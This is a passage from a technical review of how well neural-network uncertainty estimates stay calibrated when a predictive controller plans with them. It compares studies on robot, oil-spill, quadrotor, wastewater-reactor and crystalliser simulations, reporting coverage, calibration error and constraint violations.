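The two tests differ in the amount of calibration data as well as in whether the network had seen the episodes. The released model's multipliers were fitted to nine episodes, while a split that withholds two episodes leaves only one unseen episode for fitting. Singh notes that the usual guarantee for this type of correction keeps coverage within a ten-point band only if there are at least nine calibration episodes and they are exchangeable with the test episode, meaning that their order carries no information. The failures may therefore be due as much to too little calibration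 data as to any weakness in the method. Plants with few independent campaigns on record would have the same shortage.

Multipliers fitted on one model did not work on another. In 52 of 72 comparisons, using the other model's multipliers shifted coverage by clearly more than ten points. The largest shift was 67.5 points. An engineer who retrains the network has to fit the multipliers again. The correction may matter less for a controller that uses the spread only as a penalty, because Singh found that the correction did not change the order of the cumulative penalties.

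### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

Feeding each member its own forecasts assumes that the members will disagree in the states a rollout reaches once it has gone wrong. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found models for which this doesn't hold. They studied the network behind Dreamer, a method that trains policies inside a learned model of camera images. The network compresses each image into a latent state, a list of numbers with no direct physical meaning, and its rollouts are sequences of these states.

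Berger and colleagues trained the network five times on each of four simulated tasks. Alongside it, they trained five separate one-step predictors and used the predictors' disagreement as the spread. From each run they picked the ten latent states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest. They let the policy act inside the model for 50 steps from each of these states, then applied the same actions in the simulator and measured how far the predicted body positions were from the true ones.

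When rollouts began from familiar states, the spread stayed low while the position error accumulated. When they began from unfamiliar states, the spread started high but quickly fell to the same level, and the error kept growing. In plots of the latent states, the rollouts moved towards regions with plenty of training data, whether or not the real system went there, which may explain the low spread. The model also overestimated the rewards, probably because a trained policy performs well in those regions.

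The same thing could happen on the reactor if the real tank were heating towards 418 K while the model's forecast drifted back to 412 K, the most common operating point in the records. The ensemble members would agree about what happens at 412 K, and they would be right. Their disagreement measures the model's uncertainty about what happens at the predicted state, not how far that state is from the real one. A controller that penalises spread would therefore not detect the error in the plan.

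Part of the fall in spread comes from the study's design, because Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar states for their high disagreement, and extreme values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. This can't explain why the error grew, or why the spread stayed low from familiar states while the forecasts became inaccurate. Berger and colleagues treat the plots of latent states as observations, not as proof of a mechanism.

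They also ran an ensemble that predicts physical states directly, on HalfCheetah. Its rollouts from unfamiliar states became unstable, and its high spread correctly warned of this. This ensemble is the closer comparison for process control, because most plant models predict measured temperatures, flows and concentrations. However, it is a single example, and the spread of Singh's robot model, which also predicts physical states, hardly grew under the released rollout.

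### Actions unlike the recorded ones

A controller can also leave the training distribution by choosing unusual actions in a familiar state. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested whether disagreement still ranks errors when the actions change. The main test used five separately trained PreJEPA models, which predict features of camera images of a simulated running robot. Vakalis ran the same five-step action sequences in the simulator and the models from the same starting states, then compared the results.

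The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 on states and actions from a policy trained for the task. For the same networks, it was 0.027 on random states and actions (confidence interval −0.029 to 0.080). A follow-up test separately varied how unfamiliar the starting state and the actions were, in a grid of 16 combinations. Disagreement ranked errors less well as either became more unfamiliar.

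An optimising controller falls between these conditions because its inputs are far from random but differ from those of the policy that produced the records. The grid results imply that unusual inputs alone can weaken the ranking, so a designer can't rely on the ranking just because the plant is in a familiar state.

The loss may be less severe for other networks. In tests that mixed familiar and unfamiliar starting states and actions, Vakalis found a rank correlation of 0.776 for one other model family and 0.417 for another. Adding a term for the distance from the training data slightly improved the ranking for PreJEPA but, with the same weights, slightly worsened it for both of the other families. A correction that works on one network therefore needs to be tested again on another. These results concern only ranking, and Vakalis says that none of this calibrates the uncertainty.

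Vakalis also measured whether a model predicts the difference that an action makes, which ordinary forecast errors can fail to show. Suppose the reactor's model forecasts the temperature at 12:02 for coolant settings of 60% and 70%. If both forecasts are 0.3 K too high, the predicted effect of changing the setting is still exact. If one is 0.3 K too high and the other 0.3 K too low, the predicted effect is wrong by 0.6 K, which may be enough to reverse the choice. The errors are the same size in both cases, so the coverage of the intervals is also the same.

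Vakalis applied matched pairs of action sequences from the same starting state and compared their predicted and real effects on the running robot's speed. The score was $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than assuming that the action has no effect. Three versions of LeWorldModel scored between −6.33 and −3.36, far worse than assuming no effect. The changes they predicted in the image features pointed broadly in the right direction, but the component related to speed pointed the wrong way and was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. The five PreJEPA models scored about zero because they underestimated the effects.

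The highest achievable score is well below 1 because the method reads speed imperfectly from image features. Even with the real final images, it scored only 0.13 to 0.20 for LeWorldModel and about 0.39 for PreJEPA. On a second task, the severe failure appeared in only one of three training runs.

### The choices that replay leaves out

Recorded data from a real plant could not support the test on matched actions, because they show only the temperature that followed the valve setting used, not what it would have been at another setting. Vakalis, Lu and Berger and their colleagues could simulate the other outcomes because their systems were simulations. With only plant records, an engineer can check the scale of the spread on the inputs the old controller used, and its ranking across the conditions that controller met. The engineer cannot check how the spread ranks alternative inputs from the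 same state unless someone varied the inputs on purpose.

Replay also pairs inputs with states they were not chosen for. The old controller chose each recorded input in response to the real state at that moment, but once a rollout has drifted, that input is applied to a different predicted state. For example, the recorded coolant flow may rise because the real reactor is getting hot while the model predicts a cool one. The rollout then simulates heavy cooling of a cool reactor, which neither the old controller nor the new one would choose. Berger and colleagues used this mismatch to find unfamiliar states by replaying fixed action sequences. The mismatch can make a model's long-range errors look larger than they would be under a controller that plans from the model's own forecasts.

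The frequent measurements in MPC also limit the damage. The reactor's controller never relies on a forecast more than ten steps ahead, so Singh's short-horizon results are the relevant ones. In those results, the independent networks covered 50% of outcomes at one step and 23% over eight, which is better than at 100 steps but still well short of 68%.

Selection works in the other direction, because the optimiser's curse could make the overconfidence worse than on the recorded actions. Singh's results don't include this effect, since none of the forecasts involved an optimiser. Lu and colleagues come closest to measuring it, with policies whose training let them exploit the model's flaws. They found that the ranking of the uncertainty estimates got worse on one robot but not on the other, and they did not measure the scale of the estimates. Their policies also trained without any penalty on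 uncertainty, which makes the test harsher than one with a controller that avoids uncertain plans.

Vakalis compared how well five released sizes of TD-MPC2, a controller that plans inside a learned latent model, predicted rewards with how well they controlled a simulated robot. Reward-prediction error was small and nearly the same for all five. Performance varied widely and tended to be worse in models with larger errors in the predicted effect on the robot's physical variables (rank correlation −0.90). The largest model was among the best at predicting rewards but performed very badly when it planned. These results show that a model can fit the recorded rewards well and still control the robot poorly, but five models from one training recipe on one task are weak evidence for a general rule.

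## Closed-loop simulations

Tests on recorded data show how well a model forecasts the results of inputs that someone else chose. To learn whether the model's predicted uncertainty still matches its errors in operation, an experimenter has to let a planner act on the model's forecasts and measure the errors in the states the planner reaches. This is practical in simulation because the experimenter knows the true state and breaking a limit harms nobody.

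### Four models and five planners on an oil spill

The simulation by Casado-Pérez and colleagues comes closest to a full test. Four boats share a map of an oil spill on a grid of 100 × 100 cells, and the oil in each cell ranges from 0 to 1. At every step, a network receives the readings so far as a two-layer image, with one layer marking the visited cells and the other holding the measurements. It returns an estimate and a spread for every cell. A planner uses these to choose where the boats take their next readings, so its choices determine the network's next input.

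The researchers compared a five-member ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and a Gaussian process with a fourth method, evidential deep learning. This method trains a single network to output four numbers per cell: a forecast $\gamma$ and three parameters $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that describe how much evidence supports it. The two variances follow directly:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{ale}} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

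Training penalizes the network for assigning strong evidence to a wrong forecast. At every cell, the epistemic and aleatoric variances differ only by the factor $\nu$, and Casado-Pérez and colleagues accept that the epistemic variance is a heuristic, not a true posterior variance.

Two of the five planners are greedy. One sends each boat to the most uncertain cell within reach, and the other also weighs how much oil the model predicts there. Two others plan several moves ahead. An orienteering planner builds a whole path that collects as much uncertainty as possible, and a tree search simulates many sequences of moves. The last planner, ε-greedy, moves mostly at random and ignores the uncertainty, so it serves as a control.

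The three neural methods learned from 1,600 simulated spills that boats had sampled along random paths. On 400 further spills sampled in the same way, the ensemble and dropout had similar calibration errors, with a UCE of about 8 and 12 thousandths. The researchers then ran all 20 combinations of model and planner on the same 60 new maps and computed the UCE on the unvisited cells at the end of each mission (in thousandths, averaged over the maps):

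| Planner | Ensemble | Dropout | Gaussian process | Evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 15.9 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| Greedy, uncertainty only | 23.3 | 11.4 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Greedy, oil and uncertainty | 24.0 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| Orienteering | 31.6 | 10.7 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Tree search | 71.5 | 11.5 | 5.3 | 0.7 |

Dropout's UCE stayed near its offline value under every planner. The ensemble's UCE was about twice its offline value under the random (ε-greedy) planner and about nine times under the tree search. It varied greatly between maps, with a standard deviation of 48.4 for the tree search. The doubling under the random planner can't come from seeking out uncertainty, but it may come from the larger number of readings. The boats ended their missions with 640 to 1,030 visited cells, while the training examples had 82 to 570.

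The ensemble's spread still ranked cells by error in the closed loop. To measure ranking separately from scale, the researchers rescaled the spreads and errors on each map to run from 0 to 1, sorted the cells into ten groups by spread, and measured how far each group's average error was from a perfect match with its spread. The deviation was about 0.08 offline and 0.03 to 0.07 in the closed loop for the ensemble, and 0.09 to 0.16 for the Gaussian process. As in Singh's robot model, the scale of the ensemble's spread was much less reliable than its ranking.

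### Why more readings made the ensemble worse

Under the tree search, the ensemble's forecasts got worse as the boats collected more data. The table gives the root-mean-square error on unvisited cells for four travel budgets per boat. The runs with the largest budget used a different set of maps from the runs with the other three.

| Cells per boat | Ensemble | Dropout | Gaussian process | Evidential |
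|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.083 | 0.102 | 0.123 | 0.031 |
| 100 | 0.097 | 0.086 | 0.110 | 0.024 |
| 150 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.023 |
| 300 | 0.135 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.020 |

The same thing happened within single missions. The ensemble's error was lowest, at 0.074, after a fifth of the budget and then climbed to 0.135, while its average spread fell as readings accumulated. Judged by the spread alone, the map would have seemed to be improving. The predicted outline of the spill did match the true outline better with every increase in budget, but the errors were in the amounts of oil.

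The ensemble sent the boats to good places but reconstructed the spill poorly from their readings. Casado-Pérez and colleagues tested the paths and the reconstruction separately by giving each fleet's readings to every model. The evidential network reconstructed the spill from the ensemble fleet's readings with an error of 0.020, as well as it did from its own fleet's readings. In the opposite test, at a budget of 150, the ensemble reconstructed the spill from the evidential fleet's readings with an error of 0.126, compared with 0.023 for the evidential network.

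The readings differed from the training examples in number and in where they lay. In the training data, a median of 22% of the visited cells had oil in them. Fleets that followed a neural network's uncertainty took 49% to 82% of their readings on the spill, because the uncertainty was highest there. To find out whether this concentration caused the errors, the researchers took the pattern of cells that a fleet had visited on its own map and applied it to a different map. The number and arrangement of the readings stayed the same, but fewer of them fell on oil. They then compared the ensemble's error with that of the evidential network on the same readings:

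| Planner and guiding model | Readings on oil, own map | Readings on oil, other map | Ensemble's excess error, own map | Ensemble's excess error, other map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, evidential | 54% | 34% | 0.113 | 0.068 |
| Tree search, ensemble | 56% | 41% | 0.116 | 0.064 |
| Greedy (oil and uncertainty), evidential | 82% | 41% | 0.099 | 0.061 |
| Orienteering, dropout | 65% | 44% | 0.062 | 0.045 |
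| Tree search, Gaussian process | 24% | 24% | 0.042 | 0.045 |

The excess error fell where the share of readings on oil fell, with one exception among the fleets that a neural network guided, and it stayed the same where the share did, as in the last row. This is strong evidence that the concentration of readings caused much of the excess error. An excess of 0.06 to 0.07 still remained after the transplant under the tree search. The ensemble was already 0.048 worse than the evidential network on the offline test, which probably explains most of the remainder.

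The transplant shows why the forecasts got worse. It is reasonable to infer that concentration also explains the rise in the UCE, but the researchers did not test this, since they did not repeat the calibration measurement on the transplanted patterns.

### What the calibration error hides

The UCE uses squared units, so an accurate model gets a low score partly because its errors are small. Dividing the UCE by the squared error gives a fairer comparison. For the tree search at the full budget, with both quantities in thousandths:

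| Model | Squared error | UCE | UCE ÷ squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 18.2 | 71.5 | 3.9 |
| Dropout | 4.5 | 11.5 | 2.6 |
| Gaussian process | 2.9 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Evidential | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

The evidential network's UCE is about 100 times smaller than the ensemble's, mostly because its predictions are more accurate. Relative to the size of its own errors, its calibration was about as good as the Gaussian process's and about twice as good as the ensemble's. In the closed loop, its forecasts kept improving with more readings. However, it is the method the researchers were proposing, its penalty had a second round of tuning, and it was already far more accurate offline than the other networks. One study of simulated spills is weak evidence for preferring it in process control.

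The UCE also has no sign, so it can't show whether a spread is too small or too large. Here the numbers allow a deduction. The UCE adds up the amounts by which the variance exceeds the squared error and the amounts by which it falls short. Because a variance can't be negative, the shortfalls can total at most the mean squared error, so

$$\text{mean variance} - \text{mean squared error} \;\ge\; \text{UCE} - 2 \times \text{mean squared error}$$

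For the ensemble under the tree search, the right-hand side is about 71.5 − 36.4 = 35 thousandths. The average variance on unvisited cells was therefore at least about 53 thousandths, nearly three times the squared error, so the ensemble was underconfident there on average. The squared errors in the table are squares of averages over maps, which understate the true mean squared error, but the ensemble would still be underconfident unless the true figure were about twice as large.

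The study shows that the ensemble's spread shrank while its errors grew, not that its stated spread was too small across the map. This is dangerous in a different way, because a back-off based on the spread would shrink as the errors grew. The UCE also leaves out the visited cells, where the ensemble's error reached 0.45 to 0.54 under one of the greedy planners.

Mapping an oil spill also differs from controlling a plant because the boats do not affect the oil, whereas a coolant valve changes the temperature it is meant to control. These planners steer the boats toward uncertainty, while a cautious predictive controller avoids it, so the two should shift the data in different directions. The boats' planners also did not use the size of the spread. Under the tree search, fleets guided by different neural methods visited largely different cells but collected about equally informative readings.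 When the evidential network did the reconstruction for every fleet at the full budget, the choice among the three neural methods for guidance changed the error by 3% or less under both look-ahead planners. Under the two greedy planners, guidance by the ensemble or dropout led to errors 11% to 37% higher than guidance by the evidential network.

### Learned models in a quadrotor's controller

*Same World, Different Knowledge* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested predictive control on a simulated quadrotor that flies past obstacles to a goal. At each replanning step, the controller uses its model to forecast one second of flight for each of 512 candidate sequences of thrust and rotation commands, then scores them on distance to the goal, clearance from obstacles and speed. The researchers changed the model but kept the planner and the 100 test scenes the same.

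One learned model predicts changes in the quadrotor's state directly, and another adds learned corrections to simple physics. For comparison, the controller also flew with the simple physics alone and with an analytic model that uses the true physical parameters. The errors are median position errors after 20 forecast steps. The common flights are a set flown by the controller with the true-parameter model and forecast by every model.

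| Model | Error on common flights (cm) | Error on own flights (cm) | Scenes completed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple physics | 32.8 | 31.0 | 68 |
| Physics with learned corrections | 8.2 | 9.5 | 69 |
| Fully learned | 6.3 | 7.4 | 69 |
| True parameters | 2.6 | 2.6 | 69 |

The learned models' errors were 16% and 17% larger when they steered than on the common flights. Neither model outputs a spread, so the study did not measure calibration. If a designer had fitted a spread to the common flights, and the whole distribution of errors had widened in proportion to the median, the overconfidence ratio would be about 1.17. A back-off meant to allow 5% breaches would then allow about 8%, a modest loss compared with the sixfold or larger shortfalls in the replayed robot rollouts.

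The comparison probably understates the effect of replacing whatever produced the recorded data with a new controller. The common flights are also closed-loop flights through the same scenes, under the same planner. The training data came from a different controller, which followed waypoints with random disturbances added to its commands, and Min and colleagues did not report errors on those data. Medians also do not show the large errors on which a safety margin depends.

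The size of the gap also depends on how well the rest of the controller works. A separate network normally estimated the distance to obstacles from depth images. When the researchers supplied exact distances instead, the physics-based learned model's error on its own flights fell to 7.3 cm, below its error on the common flights. Crashes also fell from 21 to 4, so the error may have fallen because those flights became easier to forecast.

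Wrong inputs degraded performance far more than changing the controller did. Both learned models need the quadrotor's mass and thrust strength as inputs. Min and colleagues gave the physics-based model a mass 10% too high and a thrust 10% too low. Its median error rose from 8.2 to 61.0 cm, and it completed 8 scenes instead of 69. Errors of the same size in the opposite direction gave a larger median error, 74.7 cm, but 17 completed scenes. If the model had been an ensemble, every member would have received the same wrong inputs, so they would have shared much of this error and their disagreement would not have reflected it. Retraining with randomly perturbed mass and thrust inputs raised the number of scenes completed under the first pair of input errors to an average of 65.

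The correct-input results also show that a success rate can provide little information about a model. Forecast errors on the common flights varied by a factor of 12.6, but the number of completed scenes hardly changed. In a comparison of eight configurations, 63 scenes succeeded under all eight and 23 failed under all eight, so the outcome differed between configurations in only 14.

### A Bayesian network in a scenario tree

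*Adaptive Uncertainty Quantification for Scenario-based Control Using Meta-learning of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bao and Mohammadpour Velni, 2024) presents a controller whose plan, unlike that of the quadrotor's controller, depends on the spread of the network's forecasts. The test system is artificial, with two states and two inputs. An approximate model forecasts the next state, and a Bayesian neural network forecasts that model's error. At each step the controller draws 50 sets of weights from the network, computes the mean and standard deviation of the 50 forecasts, and branches on the mean and on the values three standard deviations above and below it. If a branch goes past a known worst-case bound on the error, the controller uses the bound instead.

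They compared this controller with one whose network adapts at every step. A small second network reads the last five states and inputs and shifts the parameters of the Bayesian network's weight distributions:

$$\theta_k = w^* + \Delta\theta_\psi(x_{k-5},u_{k-5},\dots,x_{k-1},u_{k-1})$$

$w^*$ is the starting point, and $\psi$ contains the parameters of the second network. Training adjusts both so that the shifted network forecasts the following steps well. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a model learns to adapt quickly to new data.

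In closed-loop simulation from one starting point, the controller with the ordinary Bayesian network failed to bring the first state to zero. The adaptive version stabilised the system and respected its limits. Bao and Mohammadpour Velni blame the failure on inaccurate uncertainty estimates, but it does not look like a case of overconfidence, because the ordinary network's intervals on held-out data were much wider than the adaptive network's. Its mean forecast was also much less accurate. Either problem could have caused the failure. Branches that are too wide force the controller to find a single first move that suits very different futures, and a wrong mean shifts every branch. The adaptation changed the mean and the spread together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

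The training data may also have contributed. Bao and Mohammadpour Velni drew each training input at random between −0.5 and 0.5, but the controller could use anything from −1 to 1. Three quarters of the permitted combinations of the two inputs therefore lay outside the range of the training data. The held-out data came from the same range, so testing on it could not show how the network behaved elsewhere. They state that the scenarios contain the real trajectory with high probability, but they support this with a plot of one run instead of a count of how often it happened.

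### Cutting rollouts where the members disagree

A designer can also use the spread as a switch. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start with a trained policy and an ensemble of learned models, and add predictive control on top when the robot operates. For every step of a forecast, they compute the largest distance between any two members' predictions,

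$$\max_{i,j}\,\lVert p_i(s,a) - p_j(s,a)\rVert_2 ,$$

and stop the rollout as soon as it exceeds a threshold $h$. The controller then never judges a plan by forecasts on which the members disagree strongly.

With this rule, the controller performed better than the original policy on a simulated robot arm under changed physical conditions. Without it, the controller performed worse than the original policy. The optimiser had evidently been exploiting errors in the model, and the members' disagreement identified enough of those errors to prevent this.

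Two features of the method limit how far this result generalizes. To prepare for changes in the robot's physics, the method shifts every predicted state in the direction that makes the future look worst. These shifts push rollouts away from the training data, so the cutoff fixes a problem that the method partly creates. The researchers also tuned the threshold by hand. They increased the shifts until performance in the unmodified simulator collapsed, lowered $h$ until it recovered, and repeated this until they gained no more robustness. The final thresholds were 0.05 for the arm and 5.0 for a hopping robot. This tuning corrects for a badly scaled spread, as a penalty weight does, but it requires trial runs that fail. A reactor's operators could do this only in a simulator, where prediction errors may differ from those in the real plant.

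*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) makes the general argument for such cutoffs, which is that epistemic uncertainty indicates where a model's dynamics are wrong, provided the model has enough capacity. Capacity matters because errors shared by all ensemble members, such as those of a network too simple to fit the plant, never trigger the cutoff.

In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which the disagreement did not reveal the problem that mattered, which was that the model gradually lost the obstacle from its forecasts. Their simulated car plans with a latent model trained on camera images, and five transition heads in the model supply the disagreement. The researchers trained a small classifier to detect an obstacle from the model's internal state. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it rates a random scene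 with an obstacle above a random scene without one (0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.85 on states that the model had just computed from real images, 0.79 after one forecast step and 0.71 after 15 steps.

The heads' disagreement scored 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after 15, so it gave almost no sign of an obstacle ahead. On one test route, the car avoided all nine obstacles when it had exact obstacle positions and hand-built avoidance rules, and none without them. Kwon and colleagues present this as a case study of a single trained model. They trained the classifier on states from real images, so part of its decline may come from applying it to forecast states that look different.

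A spread that does measure forecast error can still be the wrong thing to penalise. In Wang (2026), *Learning from World Feedback*, a simulated robot crosses an arena of fixed and moving obstacles that it sees only through a ring of distance sensors. The planner compares 50 candidate sequences at a time and adds a penalty to each, multiplied by a weight of 0, 1 or 5. The table gives the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision:

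| Penalty | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Predicted time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Learned collision probability | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Smallest predicted distance to an obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

The rise from 26% to 34% is about 1.75 standard errors if the episodes in the two groups are independent, so part of it could be chance. It is much clearer that penalising disagreement did not reduce collisions, while the other three penalties did. The correlation between disagreement and closeness to a collision was only about 0.11. The robot avoided places where the sensor readings were hard to forecast, which were not the places where it would hit something.

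This is not necessarily a calibration failure. Even a perfectly calibrated spread would measure only how uncertain the next sensor reading is, not whether an obstacle is nearby. Similarly, a reactor controller with a penalty on spread but no back-off avoids poorly modelled conditions, but the 420 K limit may lie in well-modelled ones. A back-off avoids this mismatch because it combines the spread with the distance to the limit. Wang restricts the finding to partially observed settings with abrupt changes in cost, and says that uncertainty penalties behave more sensibly when the state is fully observed and the dynamics are smooth.

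### Errors that the controller could have predicted

The planner can have information about an error that the uncertainty estimate lacks. *Belief-Space Planning with Planner-Conditioned Estimator Error under Intermittent Observations* (Donley and Moore, 2026) studies this in a simulated aircraft landing on a ship's deck. The paper uses a state estimator, a program that infers the aircraft's position from its sensors and reports its own uncertainty, but the same reasoning applies to a neural network's spread.

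Suppose the estimator does not receive the planner's commands. Its errors can average zero over everything it knows and still have a predictable direction once the command is known. If a command $U$ affects the state through a matrix $B$, then under their assumptions the average error given the planner's information is

$$B\,\bigl(U - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{what the estimator knows}]\bigr)$$

A test on pooled data averages out the covariance between the error and the controller's actions. For example, if a reactor's estimator assumes normal cooling and the planner has just ordered the valve half shut, that command is enough to predict that the estimate will soon be too low.

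Not knowing whether a correction will arrive adds further uncertainty. Suppose the planner expects the temperature estimate to be 2 K off, and there is a 50% chance that a measurement arrives and removes 80% of the error. The error will be either 2 K or 0.4 K, with a mean of 1.2 K and a standard deviation of 0.8 K, even if the error in each case is known exactly. A model that assumes errors average zero omits this 0.8 K.

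Donley and Moore ran 16 matched landings. A conventional planner, which penalises only the estimator's covariance, underpredicted the errors beyond two seconds by a factor of 5.73, while a planner with their error model underpredicted them by a factor of 1.31. If these factors refer to the squared error that the planner penalises, the corresponding overconfidence ratios would be about 2.4 and 1.1. The new planner landed successfully 8 times and the conventional one 6, too small a difference to show that the new planner lands more reliably.

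The factor of 5.73 is partly a result of the test design, because the researchers used an artificial estimator with a deliberate bias in these landings. Tests with a more realistic estimator gave much smaller gains. One version of the error model reduced the prediction loss by 5.5% in flight with high speeds and large offsets from the deck, but increased it by 3.0% close to the deck. Its accuracy depended on which conditions the planner visited, so it had the same weakness as the uncertainty estimate it was meant to improve.

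### Which designs measured calibration

The studies closed the loop for different purposes, and most of them measured how well the controller did its task:

| Study | Uncertainty estimate | How the planner used it | Measured with the planner running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casado-Pérez and colleagues | Ensemble, dropout, evidential network, Gaussian process | Sought high values after rescaling them | Scale and ranking of the spread, map error |
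| Min and colleagues | None | Not at all | Forecast error, completed scenes |
| Bao and Mohammadpour Velni | Bayesian neural network | Branches of a scenario tree | Stability and limits in one run |
| Herremans and colleagues | Ensemble | Cutoff for rollouts | Reward |
| Kwon and colleagues | Five-head ensemble | Bonus for exploring | Obstacle signal, obstacles avoided |
| Wang | Three-member ensemble | Penalty | Collisions, link between disagreement and collisions |
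| Donley and Moore | State estimator's covariance | Penalty | Ratio of real to predicted error, landings |

Only Casado-Pérez and colleagues scored the calibration of neural-network spreads both offline and under a planner. Donley and Moore measured scale in the closed loop, but for a different kind of estimate. Min and colleagues measured how forecast errors changed between controllers, which allows a rough estimate of how wrong a fixed spread would have become.

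Control performance is not a substitute for these measurements. A hand-tuned threshold can compensate for a spread with the wrong scale, and a controller with an accurate spread can still collide. A planner can complete the same scenes with forecasts whose errors differ twelvefold. None of the seven experiments used a neural network's spread to set the margin from a limit and then counted how often the real state fell inside the stated interval.

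## Studies in process engineering

Process engineers have built controllers that use a neural network's uncertainty estimate to decide how far to keep the plant from a limit. They mostly test these controllers on simulated plants and count how often the plant violates the limit, not how often the outcome falls inside the network's predicted interval.

### A wastewater reactor

Pohlodek, Alsmeier and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control Utilizing Bayesian Neural Networks*, simulated a five-litre reactor in which microorganisms feed on the organic matter in wastewater. It has two states, the concentration of biomass $X$ and that of its food, the substrate $S$. The controller adjusts the flow through the tank. The simulated plant and the controller's equations disagree about how fast the biomass grows:

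$$\mu_{\text{plant}} = \frac{\mu_1 S}{BX + S}, \qquad \mu_{\text{model}} = \frac{\mu_2 S}{K_S + S}$$

Crowding slows growth in the plant, but the model's growth rate depends only on the substrate. The model's two constants also contain deliberate errors of 10% and 20%.

They then trained a BNN and a Gaussian process to predict the gap between one step of the plant and one step of the model, given $X$ and $S$. The controller adds the predicted gap to its equations and carries the variance forward along the horizon. With a single state, and ignoring correlations, the rule is

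$$\sigma_{k+1}^2 = a^2\sigma_k^2 + \sigma_d^2 + \sigma_w^2$$

where $a$ is the share of a deviation that survives one step, $\sigma_d$ is the spread the network or Gaussian process reports for the gap, and $\sigma_w$ is the plant noise. The controller converts the result into a back-off for a 99% chance constraint.

The training data came from six 70-day runs of an ordinary predictive controller that used the wrong equations. Of the 2,800 points, Pohlodek and colleagues kept a fifth for testing. A Gaussian process slows down as its data grow, so they thinned its training set to 92 points. The test scores were:

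| Prediction | Root-mean-square error | NLL | Miscalibration area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomass, Gaussian process | 0.173 | −0.277 | 0.117 |
| Biomass, BNN | 0.165 | 0.478 | 0.107 |
| Substrate, Gaussian process | 0.205 | 0.148 | 0.135 |
| Substrate, BNN | 0.264 | 0.043 | 0.101 |

The miscalibration area is the area between the calibration curve and the ideal line, so zero is perfect. The BNN has a slightly better miscalibration area for both states. For biomass, its NLL is much worse, although its errors are no larger. If all the scores use the same scaled units, a constant spread equal to the root-mean-square error would have given an NLL of about −0.38, which is better than the BNN achieved with its varying spread. A constant spread half that size would have given an NLL about as bad as the BNN's, and so would one nearly four times as large.

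In the closed loop, Pohlodek and colleagues required the biomass to stay in a narrow band despite a fluctuating feed. A controller that ignored its learned model's uncertainty let the biomass fall below the band. The two stochastic controllers, one using a Bayesian neural network (BNN) and the other a Gaussian process, kept it within the limits, and the researchers conclude that the two types of model perform similarly. The Gaussian process controller took longer overall than the BNN controller once it had more than about 130 training points.

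This is good evidence that a BNN can replace a Gaussian process in such a controller, but weak evidence that its predicted spread is accurate. The calibration scores come from the old controller's runs. The only evidence from the new controllers is a plot of their trajectories, with no count of violations or measure of coverage. The test was also easy, because the controller could stay among states covered by the training runs. The band settles at about 20 mg/l (2%) either side of the 1,046 mg/l target, while the training runs had targets up to 10% away.

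Elsewhere the BNN's spread looked less trustworthy. It was larger where observations were sparse but smaller where there were none, even though the Gaussian process's uncertainty was very high in those empty regions. The network has a single hidden layer of ReLU units, and its training method gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution, so the limit that Foong and colleagues proved on uncertainty between clusters of data applies to it.

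### A slug-flow crystalliser

In a slug-flow crystalliser, air bubbles divide a liquid into slugs that travel down a tube, and crystals grow in each slug while a surrounding tube controls the temperature. *Multi-stage model predictive control for slug flow crystallizers using uncertainty-aware surrogate models* describes a detailed simulation of one, which is too complex for an optimiser to use directly. The researchers therefore ran the simulation with random inputs, recorded 50,000 training points, and fitted three kinds of small network to them.

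The plain network predicts only a value. The Bayesian last layer treats the weights of the final layer as uncertain and adds a constant noise variance. Conformalised quantile regression trains two further networks to predict the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, then widens or narrows the interval by a fixed amount chosen on unseen data. On test data with the same kind of random inputs, the quantile method's intervals covered 95.08% of outcomes against a target of 95%. The Bayesian last layer's intervals, which extend two standard deviations either side of the mean, covered 96.01% against an expected 95.45%.

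The controller maximised throughput and crystal size, subject to an upper limit on $d_{90}$, the diameter that only the largest crystals exceed. For the two models with uncertainty estimates, it used a three-way scenario tree with branches at the ends and middle of their intervals. After 35 time steps, the researchers cut the share of seed crystals in the feed to a tenth, which made $d_{90}$ much more variable.

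| Model in the controller | Time steps over the limit | Average relative violation | Average cost per step (lower is better) | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 31% | 3.7% | −5.28 | 2.1 s |
| Quantile regression | 8% | 1.0% | −4.25 | 3.8 s |
| Bayesian last layer | 32% | 2.4% | −4.88 | 3.8 s |

In one simulated run, the controller using the plain network broke the limit in more than 30% of time steps. The Bayesian last layer broke it just as often, though by less on average. The quantile method cut the violations by about three quarters, and most of the remaining ones came when the seed changed, but its objective value was a fifth lower than the plain network's. All three controllers were fast enough, because solving never took more than 6 seconds and the time step was 50 seconds.

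These violation rates allow a rough check on coverage in the closed loop. If the controller always kept its upper branch within the limit, a violation could occur only when the outcome landed above the interval. The Bayesian last layer's interval would then have covered at most 68% of outcomes, compared with 96% offline, and the quantile method's at most 92%. That assumption may have failed just after the seed change, because the limit was soft and the optimiser could plan to exceed it by accepting a penalty. The run also combined a new controller with a changed feed, so their effects can't be separated.

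The Bayesian last layer had about the right margin on average, but it failed because that margin could not grow when the process became more variable. More data would not fix this, because with 50,000 points the uncertainty in the weights was already almost zero, which left only the constant noise term.

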